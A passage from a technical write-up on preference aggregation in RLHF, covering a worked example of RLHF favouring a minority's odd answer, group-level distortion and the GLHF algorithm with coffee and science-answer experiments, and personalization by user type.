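An example with $\beta=5$ shows how RLHF can fail. Suppose 97% of users give an excellent answer a utility of 1, a plain one 0.2 and an odd one 0, while 3% give the odd answer 1 and the others 0. Nearly all the comparisons are between the excellent answer and one of the other two. The odd answer beats the excellent one 3.6% of the time and the plain answer does so 3.2% of the time, so the reward model scores the odd answer higher than the plain one. If the reference policy almost never writes the excellent answer, the KL limit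 keeps the trained policy from writing it often. RLHF then mostly produces the odd answer, which has an average utility of 0.03, compared with 0.19 for the plain answer. Nash learning uses direct comparisons between these two answers, and the plain answer wins 71% of them.

Here RLHF serves a tiny minority at almost everyone else's expense, the reverse of what happened in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments. The failure depends on comparing responses from a very different distribution than the reference policy's. Brodkey and colleagues report a 2026 result by Oko and colleagues for a version of RLHF that caps the fitted rewards. If both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, as it does for Nash learning.

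### Holding each group to its own best

A group can be badly served even when distortion for the whole population is low. Brodkey and colleagues therefore compute a distortion for each group, comparing the group's welfare with what it would be under the best single policy for that group. Theirs is the closest recent work to minimising group regret, although it uses ratios and lets the model treat groups differently.

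The GLHF algorithm keeps a policy and a weight for each group. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of those groups' policies. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the policies and weights of all the user's groups. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most the Gölz bound, even when groups overlap.

Distortion can be lower in groups whose members agree. A group's extra loss is proportional to the gap between what its members would get if each received their favourite response and what they get from the best shared policy. Without a KL limit, that gap is the constant $G$ from earlier, computed within the group. If all members have the same favourite, $G$ is zero and the distortion approaches 1.

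One experiment used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and gave the algorithm one simulated comparison per person. It had six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The other experiment used 1,497 artificial respondents that Brodkey and colleagues assembled from a language model's ratings of six answers to a science question.

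| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing uniformly at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, learning one policy for everybody left the worst-off group further from its best result than ignoring the feedback did. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly because their tastes differed from the average, which favours a method that uses group membership. The guarantee also covers only the listed groups. If group membership doesn't help predict what people want, GLHF can't improve on the general bound.

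### Finding out who is asking

GLHF relaxes the requirement that everyone share one policy. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) takes that requirement as given when the model can't observe a user's type, and treats expected reward across types as the natural target. If the model knows the type, it can give A to user 1 and B to user 2. Both regrets are then zero, and max-min and minimax regret no longer conflict.

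Some conflict remains even when the model can guess a user's type well. If it identifies each type correctly 90% of the time, minimax regret always gives A to users who appear to be type 1, and gives B two-thirds of the time to users who appear to be type 2. The worst-case regret falls from 0.86 to 0.40. Max-min still gives everyone B, because any chance of a type 2 user getting A lowers the worst-case value.

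*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) modifies GRPO to standardise each response's reward against past rewards in the user's own preference cluster. Language-model judges preferred the results to those of standard GRPO.

The developer can also ask users about their preferences, as Zilberstein and colleagues did in the heart-transplant study. They kept the questions manageable by assuming that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of the outcomes. They proved that without such an assumption, finding the best outcome for just two people can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. They also rescaled each person's weights to the same total before averaging, which gave every participant equal influence, however much the result mattered to them.

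Knowing who the user is doesn't reveal that user's true reward, and dividing people into groups leaves less data for each group. In GLHF's guarantee, the main error term for a group with 1% of the users is ten times as large as for the whole population. A developer who fits a separate reward model to that group therefore needs a larger budget $\delta$ for the model's errors, and still has to choose between worst-case value and worst-case regret for the group's policy.
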